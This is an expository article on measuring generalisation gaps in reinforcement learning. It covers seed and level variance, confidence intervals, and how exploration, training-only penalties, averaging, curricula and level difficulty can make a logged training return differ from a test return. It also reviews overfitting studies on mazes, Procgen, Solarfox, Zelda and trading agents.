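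When acting greedily, the same 25-million-step agents returned 3.55 on training levels and 0.92 on held-out ones. The training return is at chance and the test return is far below it, so the gap of about 2.6 can't be read as the loss of a skill on new levels.

Even a policy trained without seeing the screen can beat random play, for example by always moving right in coinrun. Cobbe and colleagues used the returns of such blind policies as the zero of their score scale, on which 1 is roughly the best possible return. On that scale, Keshari's coinrun agents scored 0.14 on held-out levels and the dodgeball agents scored −0.02, although both clearly beat random play.

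### How many agents, levels and episodes

A measured return depends on the random seed used in training, the levels in the test and luck within each episode. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a red ball that is often out of sight. With s training seeds, m levels and r episodes per level, the variance of the average return is:

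A/s + B/(s × m) + C/(s × m × r) + D/m

A is the variance between training seeds, and D is the variance in difficulty between levels. B is the variance that arises because particular levels are easier for some agents than for others, and C is the variance from chance within episodes. Only the term with C shrinks when each agent plays the same levels more often.

Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each and tested them on 64 levels. With one episode per level, reliably detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points between the networks would take 3 seeds, detecting 10 points would take 11, and detecting 5 points would take 43. Playing every level three times would only lower that last number to 36, because most of the variation came from the training seeds.

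The term D/m cancels when two agents play the same levels, but not in a generalisation gap, because the two returns come from different levels. For the simpler network in this experiment, D was 0.0911. With 64 test levels, that term alone makes the 95% interval for success on new levels extend about 7.4 points on either side. Reducing this to 5 points would take at least 140 levels, however many agents the experimenter trained. In Procgen, where new levels are easy to generate, playing 1,000 test levels once is therefore better than playing 100 levels ten times. Keshari's intervals leave out this uncertainty because they come from resampling agents that all played the same 100 held-out levels.

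The number of episodes needed depends on the policy as well as the game. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, ran each frozen policy 256 times on simulated walking tasks. With noise added to a four-legged robot's actions, the median distance between a return and the policy's median return was 119 for one popular algorithm and less than 1 for another. In heist, the returns of a policy that succeeds 30% of the time have a standard deviation of 4.6, so the standard error of its average return over 384 episodes is 0.23.

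Running more episodes does not make up for having few agents. Six agents playing 384 episodes each produce 2,304 results, but each agent's results all depend on the same training run. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, accounts for this by first drawing training seeds at random, with repeats allowed, and then drawing test items within each seed. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the result varies, but the study had only three seeds and describes its intervals as approximate.

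Such resampling is called bootstrapping, and researchers often use it to calculate a confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. The older method assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve, and calculates the interval from n agents as:

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

The multiplier t is 4.303 for three agents, 2.571 for six and 2.262 for ten. In heist at 8 million steps, six agents had an average gap of 1.54, with a standard error of 0.16. The formula gives an interval from 1.13 to 1.95, whereas Keshari's bootstrap interval runs from 1.26 to 1.82. The bootstrap interval is about a third narrower because six results cannot represent the full range of agents that training could produce. Both intervals are well above zero, so the choice of interval does not matter here, but it could for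 a smaller gap.

Agarwal and colleagues measured this problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows agents only two to three hours of play per game. They trained one algorithm 200 times on every game and checked how often bootstrap intervals from small samples contained the result of all 200 runs. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but worked well with ten. Ten runs were enough for a score averaged over all 26 games, with runs resampled separately within each game. A gap in a single game uses far fewer results, so it may need more runs.

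Three agents can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, trained each method with 20 seeds. The interval typically extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few agents happened to do equally well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which about 5% of agents failed badly. A group of ten agents would include no such failure about 60% of the time, and the average would then be too high and seem more certain than it is.

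For comparisons across many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of results before averaging. It varies less from one experiment to the next, but in a single game it can hide the failures that a test should reveal. They also reanalysed published Procgen comparisons with ten runs per game and found that several methods meant to improve on an earlier one had only a 50–70% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

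### Negative gaps and tests chosen in advance

In starpilot at 8 million steps, Keshari's agents averaged 18.12 on training levels and 18.35 on held-out levels. The gap is −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.48. Because the interval includes zero, these results do not establish that the agents play better on new levels. They do not rule out overfitting either, since the interval includes positive gaps of up to 0.48. In the runs of 25 million steps, the gap was +2.11, with an interval from 1.39 to 2.77.

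With greedy actions, the gap in starpilot at 8 million steps was −1.26, and the interval, from −2.71 to 0.20, again includes zero. Fisher's method, however, gave a p-value of 0.003 after correction. The two results are compatible because the interval concerns the average gap over all agents, whereas Fisher's method combines a separate test for each agent, and one or two of those tests can be enough to make its p-value small. A researcher who chose between the two methods after seeing the results could report either a significant negative gap or no gap.

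Testing many games also raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Keshari used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. After correction, the sampled policy was clearly above the floor on held-out levels in five of the eight games. Bigfish and bossfight remained inconclusive, even though all six agents in each game scored above the floor.

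An inconclusive test does not show that a policy plays at chance. For that claim, Keshari required a separate test showing that the return was within a set margin of the floor (about 0.3 for heist). The heist agents did not pass this test at 8 million steps, so neither test settled whether their held-out return differed from chance.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because people tend to read "not significant" as "no effect". A confidence interval is more useful for a gap because it shows how large the gap could be. But if researchers compute intervals for many games and several versions of the gap, then report only those that exclude zero, they will mislead readers as much as if they had reported only the significant tests.

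Keshari wrote the study's plan after a first analysis of the same 8-million-step checkpoints, and one of the counts changed as a result. The study also covers only one algorithm and half of the Procgen games, and most conditions have just three seeds per network. The 8-million-step agents were modestly trained, averaging 0.19 on held-out levels on the scale of Cobbe and colleagues. Agents with more training might have more sharply peaked policies, for which the action rule matters less. The longer runs do not settle this, because they also used 256 parallel copies of each game instead of 16 and made about a fifth as many policy updates. Any of these changes could therefore explain the differences between the 8-million-step and 25-million-step results, including the growth of the starpilot gap.

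## How a negative training return can go with a positive test return

A training log can end at a return of −14 while the finished agent averages +6 on levels it has never played. The two figures usually differ for reasons other than the agent being better at new levels than at the ones it practised on. Exploration, penalties that apply only in training, averaging over older policies and extra practice on hard levels can each push the logged training return below zero. These effects disappear when the experimenter re-measures the final policy on the training levels exactly as on the test levels. A gap may still remain because the test levels give any policy a higher return or because the agent was lucky in the test.

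### Exploration during training

An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never find a better one, so many algorithms make it act at random some of the time. In the ε-greedy scheme, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise. If the experimenter switches off the random actions for the test, the agent faces their risks only in training.

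As a constructed example, suppose an agent has to walk ten steps along the edge of a cliff. It receives +10 at the goal and −50 if it falls, and either event ends the episode. The agent has already learned the way, but at each step there is a 5% chance that a random action takes it over the edge. (With four directions to choose from, one of them leading over the edge, ε = 0.2 gives this figure.) If the other random actions do no harm, the agent survives all ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, and its training return is:

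0.95¹⁰ × 10 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰) × 50 ≈ −14.1

Without random actions, the same policy always reaches the goal and returns +10. With these rewards, the average return is negative when the agent falls in more than one episode in six. Over ten steps, a chance of falling of about 1.8% per step produces that rate.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use a similar task, cliff walking, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms, both of which act at random 10% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will act greedily afterwards, so it learns the shortest path, right along the edge. Sarsa's estimates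 account for the random actions, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. Because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off the cliff during training, it averages about −50 per episode, compared with about −25 for Sarsa. But when the random actions are turned off, Q-learning's path takes 13 steps and returns −13, the best possible result.

Both Q-learning figures are negative because the task has no positive rewards. Every episode ends at the goal, so a bonus of 20 for reaching it would raise every return by 20. The Q-learning agent would then average about −30 in training and +7 without random actions.

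Random actions are just as harmful in some real games. In Q*bert, an Atari game, the character hops around a pyramid and can lose a life by hopping over the edge. Machado and colleagues cite it as a game where replacing a few of the agent's actions with random ones could badly disrupt its play. They prefer "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, because the agent can stop before it reaches the edge and will probably not slide over. How much a disturbance lowers the training return therefore depends on whether the agent can correct for it.

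The extreme case is the agent Machado and colleagues warn about, which explores throughout training and stops only for the evaluation. Many algorithms reduce ε during training, so exploration may only slightly lower the returns of the last logged episodes, but the experimenter needs to check. In *MDP Playground*, a set of small test environments for finding faults in agents, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) describe a DQN agent whose returns followed an odd pattern. They checked its settings and found that its ε stayed fixed while the other agents' exploration decayed.

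Exploration can also differ sharply between training and testing by design. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) uses a set of rules to propose share trades and an agent to decide which to carry out. With probability ε, the agent accepts a trade regardless of how often that kind of trade has won. Otherwise, it accepts the trade only if that kind has won often enough. ε was 0.7 in training and 0.1 in testing, so most of the trades behind the training return were accepted regardless of their record.

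The experimenter can check for this cause by running the final checkpoint on the training levels twice, once with the random actions and once without. In the cliff example, the two runs return −14.1 and +10. Random actions can also raise the return, as they did for Keshari's miner agents, which scored far better when they sampled their actions than when they acted greedily. If an agent acts equally randomly in training and in the test, exploration lowers or raises both returns and is unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

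### Penalties and disturbances that exist only in training

Experimenters often train with a reward that differs from the one they care about. Suppose a simulated robot receives 12 per episode for the distance it walks, and the training reward also subtracts 15 for the energy it uses. The logged training return is then −3. If the test counts only distance, the same walk has a return of +12.

Rescaling the rewards can have the same effect. Machado and colleagues describe Atari agents that learn only from the sign of each reward, so every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. If an episode brings two rewards of 50 and ten of −1, the true score is +90, but a log that sums the rescaled rewards would show −8.

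Training-only bonuses raise the logged training return instead. Some tasks in *MDP Playground* reward the agent only for completing a whole sequence of states, but an optional setting also rewards partial sequences. Rajan and colleagues used this setting in training and turned it off for evaluation, to see what the agents had learned.

The same researchers also studied disturbances in their basic environment, which has eight actions and eight states, two of which end the episode. With a probability called the transition noise, the environment moves to a random wrong state instead of the one the action should lead to. They trained DQN, an extension of it called Rainbow, and a policy-gradient method called A3C, with ten seeds for each setting. Even noise of 0.02 clearly lowered the training returns. They then evaluated the trained agents without noise. Training with noise had lowered these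 evaluation returns too, but by less than the training returns.

Even a little noise can greatly reduce the training return. Two of the seven possible wrong states end the episode, so noise of 0.02 ends it about once in 175 steps. An agent that could otherwise collect rewards for 100 steps would have about 44% of its episodes cut short, even though it made no mistake. Without the noise, the same policy collects its full return.

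A3C even did better in evaluation after training with some noise. Rajan and colleagues suggest that it explores too little without noise, and they point out that a low level of transition noise works almost like ε-greedy exploration. The benefit was clear only when the rewards were not too noisy. Episode length may also explain part of the difference between training and evaluation returns. Evaluation episodes stopped after 100 steps, but the researchers do not mention this limit for training. If training episodes could run longer, an agent whose episode ended early would have missed more reward in training than in evaluation.

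These experiments involved no new levels, so they show that training conditions alone can make the two returns differ. In the identity that splits the difference into a measurement part and a generalisation gap, this effect belongs to the measurement part, which is the first bracket. Running the final policy on the training levels with the test's reward function, episode limit and disturbances checks for it. Logging each part of the reward separately also helps. In the robot example, the log would show +12 for distance and −15 for energy, making it clear that the −3 came from the energy penalty and not from poor walking.

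### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that when disturbances lower returns in training, it can be better to train without them, even if the test will include them. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

They built simple grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and varied the layouts, the noise and the behaviour of the ghosts and the opposing paddle, which gave 60 variants. To add noise, they computed the probability of each next state, added a random number to each probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1. This allowed moves that were impossible in the original game. For each noisy game, they compared agents trained with the noise to agents trained without it, and tested both with the noise. They trained 500 agents of each kind for 1,000 episodes.

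In many of the variants, the agents trained without noise did better on the noisy test. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport. Most experiments used algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, but the researchers report consistent results with DQN on Pac-Man.

The effect tended not to appear when the two agents had tried different state-action pairs during training. An agent that never encountered a situation in the game without noise has not learned how to act when noise puts it there. The paper reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between this difference in exploration and the difference in reward. Under the paper's own definitions, the correlations should be negative, so the signs are probably an error, and the comparison of group averages is more reliable evidence.

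The Indoor-Training Effect compares two agents' test returns, whereas a generalisation gap compares one agent's training and test returns. Suppose agent A gets a return of 300 in quiet training and 200 on the noisy test, while agent B gets 150 in noisy training and 150 on the same test. The Indoor-Training Effect is A's advantage of 50 on the test. Neither agent does better on the test than in training, since A's return falls by 100 and B's stays the same. Agents in the study also did worse as noise increased, so an agent trained without noise would normally have a higher return in training than on a noisy test. The effect is a reason to consider quieter training, but it cannot explain why an agent's training return is below its own test return.

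### Averages over older policies

The logged training return is a running average, so it lags behind an improving policy. If the return rises steadily from −8 to +4 over the averaging window, the logged return is −2, but a test of the final policy on equally hard levels would give about +4. The logged return is an accurate average for the whole window, while the test measures only the policy at the end.

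Shortening the window reduces this error but makes the average noisier. In this example, the last ten of the window's 100 episodes average about +3.5, close to the final policy's +4. But if single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 10, shortening the window from 100 episodes to ten raises the standard error of the average from 1 to 3.2. Re-measuring the final checkpoint avoids this trade-off because the experimenter can run as many episodes as needed without the policy changing.

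Some measures of training return average over the whole run. One is the area under the learning curve, which Machado and colleagues discuss as a way to summarise performance during training. Rajan and colleagues use such an average in some of their experiments. These averages are higher for agents that learn quickly, so an agent that learns late can finish well and still have a negative average. For example, if an agent's return is −8 for the first 60% of the episodes and +4 for the rest, its average is −3.2.

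The effect reverses if the policy gets worse towards the end of training, as one did in the Atari game Centipede. Plotting the returns in order shows which case applies, and re-evaluating the final checkpoint on the training levels shows how large the effect is.

### Extra practice on hard levels

Even if the training and test sets contain the same mix of levels, their average returns can differ because the agent may play some training levels more often than others. Suppose a policy earns an average return of +6 on easy levels and −4 on hard ones. If 80% of its training episodes use hard levels, its training return is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard levels, the same policy averages +1. Its training return is negative whenever hard levels make up more than 60% of the training episodes.

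Some training methods create this imbalance on purpose. Prioritised level replay, for example, replays levels more often when the agent seems to have more to learn from them. Other methods change the difficulty as the agent improves. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested one such method, Progressive PCG (procedural content generation), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. Their program creates a new level for every episode, with a difficulty between 0 and 1. The difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss.

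Under this rule, the difficulty rises as long as the agent wins more than half its episodes, and it settles where the agent wins about half. The agent can keep improving while its logged return hardly moves, because the levels get harder at the same pace. If a win is worth +5 and a loss −10, for instance, the logged return will stay near −2.5 until the difficulty reaches its maximum. An agent that wins 80% of a fixed set of test levels would average +2 on them.

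In Frogs, where the player has to cross roads and rivers, agents trained with the rule won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty, while agents trained only at that difficulty won none. The log would have been a poor measure of this progress.

In Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems among falling boulders, the rule had the opposite effect on the training return. The agents stopped winning when the difficulty reached 0.2, so they trained only on easy levels and scored well there. At the highest difficulty they averaged 4.86, not far above the 3.71 of a random player, while agents that had trained at that difficulty throughout averaged 8.32. Training levels that are too easy can therefore create a positive difference that is due only partly to overfitting, or not at all.

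One can check this by running the final policy on every training level equally often, or by reporting returns separately for each difficulty. In the example with easy and hard levels, the policy gets +6 on easy levels and −4 on hard ones in both the training and test sets, so it has no generalisation gap at either difficulty.

### Test levels that pay more

Test return can also stay above training return after careful re-measurement if the test levels are easier to score on than the training levels. Solarfox, one of the games that Justesen and colleagues used, is a clear example. The player moves constantly and collects gems while avoiding enemy fire and the borders of the level. The researchers tested agents on generated levels and on five human-designed levels. On the same levels, they also ran a player that chose its actions uniformly at random.

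The random player averaged −4.55 on generated levels of the highest difficulty. On the five human-designed levels, its averages were +2.03, +1.13, and three between −4.80 and −5.49. If an experimenter used the generated levels as the training set and the +2.03 level as the test set, this player would have a negative training return and a positive test return without having learned anything.

The two levels where the random player did better also have the highest maximum scores, 70 and 62, so it may come across more rewards there. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the random player did about as badly on the generated levels as on the remaining human-designed ones, even though the generated levels have a much higher maximum score (about 52, compared with 32 to 34).

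Random floors also help interpret trained agents' returns. The table shows results for an agent that Justesen and colleagues trained for 40 million steps on generated levels of the highest difficulty. Its return on new levels from the same generator can stand in for a training return, because every training episode used a new level. The last column is calculated from the other three as (agent − random) / (maximum − random).

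| Solarfox levels | Random player | Trained agent | Maximum | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | −4.55 | 32.43 | 51.83 | 66% |
| Human-designed, level 0 | −5.49 | 22.00 | 32.00 | 73% |
| Human-designed, level 1 | −4.80 | 21.83 | 32.00 | 72% |
| Human-designed, level 2 | −5.41 | 26.00 | 34.00 | 80% |
| Human-designed, level 3 | 2.03 | 43.96 | 70.00 | 62% |
| Human-designed, level 4 | 1.13 | 28.16 | 62.00 | 44% |

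On level 3, the agent achieved a slightly smaller share of what was possible than on generated levels, even though it scored 11.5 points more and the raw gap was therefore negative. On levels 0 to 2, it scored less than on generated levels but achieved a larger share. The difference therefore changes sign for four of the five levels once the scale accounts for both the floor and the maximum. Subtracting only the floor would still leave the level 3 score higher, at 41.9 against 37.0. The percentages are rough because they come from a single training run, but they show that a comparison of raw returns can mean little when the levels come from different designers.

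Justesen and colleagues also found the opposite case, a positive training return with a negative test return. In their version of Zelda, the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. Agents trained on one human-designed level for 60 million steps had a return of 6.97 on that level, out of a maximum of 8. On three of the other four human-designed levels, their returns were −0.45, −0.53 and −0.58, while the random player's returns on the same levels were 0.17, −0.11 and 0.18. On the fourth, their return was 0.07, slightly more than the random player's −0.07.

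In Zelda, differences between the levels' floors cannot explain the gap. The random player returned 0.26 on the training level and within 0.4 points of that on the others, whereas the trained agents' returns dropped by about seven points, falling below the random player's on most of the other levels. The researchers conclude that the agents had memorised their training level.

### Rising markets

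In financial trading, a rising market is the equivalent of a generous test level. An agent that mostly holds shares will make money then even if it cannot predict prices, and a random trader may be too weak a baseline to show this. The usual alternative is buy-and-hold, which means buying shares at the start of the period and keeping them until the end.

Suppose an agent loses 6% in a training period and gains 3% in a test period. If buy-and-hold lost 8% in the first period and gained 5% in the second, the agent beat the market by two percentage points in training and trailed it by two in the test. Its raw return was higher in the test period even though it did worse relative to the market.

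Paiva, Felizardo and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Trading Systems*, include this baseline. They trained agents on two years of hourly prices and tested them on the following 77 days, for 20 assets and five successive test periods. The first test period was one of market growth, and the second included the crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some agents also received a measure of how optimistic the news headlines were. These were the average returns per test period:

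| Strategy | No trading costs | Costs of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without news | 1.98% | 1.41% |
| Agent with news | 2.83% | 1.79% |
| Buy-and-hold (no cost counted) | 2.43% | 2.43% |

Every average test return is positive, but only the agent with news and no trading costs beat buy-and-hold. Training returns in these experiments were strongly positive and kept rising, to about ten times the buy-and-hold return, while test returns fluctuated without a clear trend. A positive test return can hide overfitting in trading, just as it can on a game level where rewards are easy to get.

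The agent that Deep and colleagues built gained 0.55% a year over 34 test periods, while a fund that tracks the American stock market gained 13.2%. But the agent kept about 80% of its money in cash, so its return moved by only 0.058% for each 1% move in the market. That exposure alone would have earned about 0.77% a year, so the agent's whole gain could come from rising stock prices. The researchers could not distinguish its return beyond market exposure from zero.

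Testing in several kinds of market is a further safeguard. Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* that a single validation period can give a biased result, for instance if it contains a strong upward trend. They divide the historical data into five blocks and hold out a different pair to validate each agent each time, which gives ten combinations. Their final test covered two months in 2022 when the cryptocurrency market crashed twice, and they compared the agents with a market index and an equal-weight portfolio of the currencies. An agent that beats those baselines in a falling market has at least not relied on rising prices, although a cautious agent could also beat them by holding cash, without predicting anything.

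### Chance

A short test can give a positive average return by luck, even if the training and test levels are equally hard. Suppose an agent's true average return is −2 on both sets of levels, and the standard deviation of single-episode returns is 10. The average in the training log is very close to −2 because it covers thousands of episodes. The average of ten test episodes has a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.16, so zero is 0.63 standard errors above the true value. If such averages roughly follow a bell curve, about 26% of ten-episode tests will give a positive result.

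Out of twenty equally poor agents, about five would therefore show a positive test return. The best of the twenty would average about +3.9, and a researcher who reported only that agent would appear to have found one that fails in training but succeeds on new levels. With 100 test episodes per agent, the chance of a positive result falls to about 2%. The extra episodes should use new levels instead of repeating the same ten.

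The trading results of Deep and colleagues show the same problem in real data. The agent made a profit in 14 of the 34 test periods, each about three months long. A researcher who tested it in only one period would have had a 41% chance of reporting a gain. Over all 34 periods, the average return was +0.14% per quarter, with a 95% interval from −0.12% to +0.43%, so even ten years of data did not establish that the agent makes money.

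A confidence interval is the natural way to check whether a positive test return could be due to chance. If one of the agents with a true return of −2 happened to average +1 over ten episodes, its 95% interval would run from about −6 to +8. A negative gap needs the same check. In Keshari's starpilot experiment, the gap was negative but its interval included zero.

### When several causes act at once

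A real overfitting problem can hide behind any of these effects. Suppose the cliff agent returns +6 on new cliffs with the random actions off. With +10 for the goal and −50 for a fall, this means that it falls on one new cliff in fifteen, although it never falls on the cliffs it trained on. If the final policy was in use for the whole of the logged period, the difference between the log and the test is:

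−14.1 − 6 = (−14.1 − 10) + (10 − 6) = −24.1 + 4 = −20.1

The agent does 4 points worse on new levels than on training levels. Exploration hides this generalisation gap by lowering the logged training return so much that the agent appears to do 20 points better on new levels.

The experimenter can uncover the gap with either action rule, provided that both returns use the same one. If falls caused by random actions and falls caused by the policy's own mistakes are independent, the four possible measurements are:

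| | Random actions on | Random actions off |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | −14.1 | +10.0 |
| Test levels | −16.5 | +6.0 |
| Generalisation gap | +2.4 | +4.0 |

In both columns, the agent does worse on new levels. The gap is smaller with random actions on because they turn some successes on the training levels into falls, while on the new levels the agent would have failed in those cases anyway. The misleading −20.1 comes from comparing the top left return with the bottom right one.

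There is good evidence for most of the causes, but a limited search found no published run in which one trained agent had a negative training return and a positive test return. The closest example is the random player in Solarfox, which had not been trained. Deep and colleagues plot training returns against test returns for their trading agent but don't list the values, so it is unclear whether any of the periods in their paper qualifies. The combination may well occur in unpublished logs, since it needs only a task with penalties and an agent that explores. There is no evidence on which cause is most common in practice, and there won't be until someone documents a case with a re-measured training return.

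In the table below, a negative sign means that the cause makes the training return lower than the test return.

| Cause | Sign of training minus test return | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration during training | Usually negative, positive if random actions help | Run the final policy on the training levels with the test's action rule |
| Penalties or disturbances only in training | Negative, but training-only bonuses make it positive | Use the same reward function and settings for both returns |
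| Averaging over older policies | Negative while the agent improves, positive after a decline | Re-measure the final checkpoint on the training levels |
| Extra practice on hard levels | Negative, positive if training favours easy levels | Play all training levels equally often, or compare returns at each difficulty |
| Level sets with different floors | Either | Run a random policy on both sets, or use buy-and-hold in trading |
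| Chance | Either | Test on more levels and with more agents, and report an interval |

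## When a training return above the test return shows overfitting

A policy that earns more on its training levels than on new ones has not necessarily overfitted. The difference is good evidence of overfitting only under four conditions:

1. The experimenter measured both returns in the same way, with the same checkpoint and action rule.
2. The two sets of levels are equally hard. Random draws from one generator ensure this, apart from luck.
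3. The training return is clearly above the random floor. Otherwise the agent has no skill to lose on new levels, as with the greedy heist agents, whose training return was at chance.
4. The gap is larger than its uncertainty. With the same average and spread, a gap that is clearly above zero for six agents could be due to chance for three.

### Equal training returns, different test returns

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a training return can be a poor guide to performance on new levels. They built a maze game in which two objects are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode. Running into a wall gives a reward of −0.01, and failing to take the key within 200 steps gives −1. The best possible return is 2.1 in every maze. The easiest mazes are empty 9-by-9 rooms. The harder ones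 measure 13 by 13 and contain either eight scattered blocks or walls that form tunnels.

The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels with A3C, which runs several copies of the game in parallel and uses all of them to update one network. They added another copy that ran the latest network on separate test levels without updating it. This let them track training and test returns throughout training, using sampled actions for both.

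For every setting they trained 20 agents with varied networks and kept the few with the highest training returns. In the empty rooms, the three best agents of each type averaged:

| Training levels | Training return, both types | Test return, convolutional network | Test return, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
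| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Every group had a perfect training return, so training return could not distinguish them. On new levels, the groups' results ranged from perfect play to a negative return. In the harder mazes, training returns also reached the maximum, while test returns were lower than in the empty rooms.

The ten-level agents meet the conditions well. Their training and test mazes came from the same generator, and a random player would have had a negative return because it usually runs out of time. Keeping only the best agents can inflate the training return, but here the average could not exceed the maximum of 2.1. The researchers give no interval for these averages, but a gap of more than 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The Zelda agents that did well only on their one training level are a similar case, but their levels were designed by hand and may have differed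 in difficulty.

### Why sticky actions and random starts missed it

Atari games have no separate test levels, so researchers commonly add randomness to the game during evaluation. Zhang and his colleagues tried two common methods, sticky actions and random starting positions. They used each method in training to prevent overfitting and in evaluation to detect it.

Neither random starts nor sticky actions prevented overfitting. Training with random starts raised the test returns a little, but the agents could still learn almost perfect behaviour on mazes whose rewards followed no pattern. The results with sticky actions were similar.

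Sticky actions also failed to detect overfitting. The researchers took agents trained without them and replayed the training mazes with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly. Sticky actions do defeat the Brute, which replays a fixed sequence of button presses, because one unwanted move can ruin the rest of the sequence. The maze agents choose actions based on the screen, and an unwanted move only puts them in a neighbouring cell, which they have probably visited in training because they sample their actions. The researchers compare what the ten-level agent learned to a "soft" lookup table, which still works after small disturbances.

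Even a 99% chance of a sticky action lowered the returns only slightly. A sticky action makes the game carry out the action the agent chose one step earlier, which is usually still a sensible move. A stricter rule repeats the last action the game actually carried out. When the chance of repeating was high, every agent failed under this rule, whether it had trained on ten mazes or 10,000, so neither rule could be used to identify the overfitted agents.

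Random starts disturb the agent more and can expose some overfitting. In one training maze, the ten-level agent normally played perfectly, but from a new starting position it stayed trapped in a corner for the whole episode and lost 1.34 points. However, random starts did not expose the overfitting of an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. It had learned the general skill of navigating from any position, but its choice of objects was pure overfitting, because it had memorised which ones to take in each maze. The researchers picked these example mazes by hand, but the average returns of agents trained on random rewards also stayed high under both checks.

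They recommend separate test levels even for environments that are already random.

### Training on random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues created the random rewards by reversing the sign of each object's reward with some probability. A level's seed determined the reversals, so the same maze always had the same rewards. They then rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1. When the probability of reversal is 0.5, an agent cannot tell from an object's appearance whether it is worth taking, so it can do consistently well only by recognising the maze and remembering its rewards.

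Agents with convolutional networks still reached training returns of 2.1 on 10 and 100 such mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. Their test returns were all negative. The test mazes kept the normal rewards, so the gap partly reflects a change of task. The high training returns themselves are the evidence for memorisation, because the training mazes contained no general rule about rewards to learn.

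Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, designed a similar test for control tasks such as Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They divided the states into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers stayed fixed for each training seed but differed between seeds. The researchers trained agents on these altered rewards and evaluated them on the original ones.

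The agent learned the random reward when it trained on one seed, but with 100 seeds it could not memorise them all and learned the true reward instead. Its performance collapsed only when the experimenters altered the reward in every region. Results were similar in Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball at a goal.

The one-seed result is weak evidence of memorisation because a single seed has one fixed reward function, which an agent can learn by ordinary trial and error without telling levels apart. The result with 1,000 mazes is stronger because the agent had to remember which rewards belonged to which maze. The researchers point out a further weakness with Cartpole, where any positive reward encourages the agent to keep the episode going, as the original task requires. An agent can therefore do well on the true reward even if it has learned a random one.

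An agent that succeeds on a random-reward test can memorise that number of levels with its network and training time, but it may not memorise them when the rewards follow a rule. In the maze study, convolutional agents reached 2.0 on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. Those trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes also reached 2.0 on new mazes, so they learned something general even though they were able to memorise that many levels.

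Testing whether an agent can learn random rewards is most useful for judging a training return when there is no test return. If the agent can memorise 1,000 levels, a perfect score on 1,000 training levels is no evidence of a general skill. If it fails to learn random rewards on that many levels, memorisation is a less likely explanation for a high return on ordinary levels. Failure is not conclusive, though, because the agent might have memorised the levels with more training.

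### How the gap grows during training

Overfitting can develop late in training, after the agent has improved on both training and test levels. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained it with PPO in the standard simulator and tested it with added noise or changes to the robot and its surroundings, such as a heavier body or wind. Their test score is the sum of the returns at increasing disturbance strengths. The training return and test score rose together at first, but the test score fell later in training.

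The test score is on a different scale from the training return, so subtracting one from the other would not give a generalisation gap. The disturbed conditions may also be harder than the standard simulator for any policy, but their difficulty stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the score fell. The score more likely fell because the policy became too specialised to the simulator's exact conditions.

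The same study shows why returns should be measured in the same way before they are compared. Its PPO agents had an average training return of 3,129 in Walker2d, but scored about 3,700 when tested without any disturbance. The researchers do not explain the difference, but exploration during training or averaging over older policies could account for it. When they added moderate noise to the robot's observations, the test return was 2,522. Compared with the reported training return, the noise seems to have lowered the return by about 600 points. The drop is about 1,200 points when measured from the undisturbed test, which the researchers ran in the same way as the noisy one.

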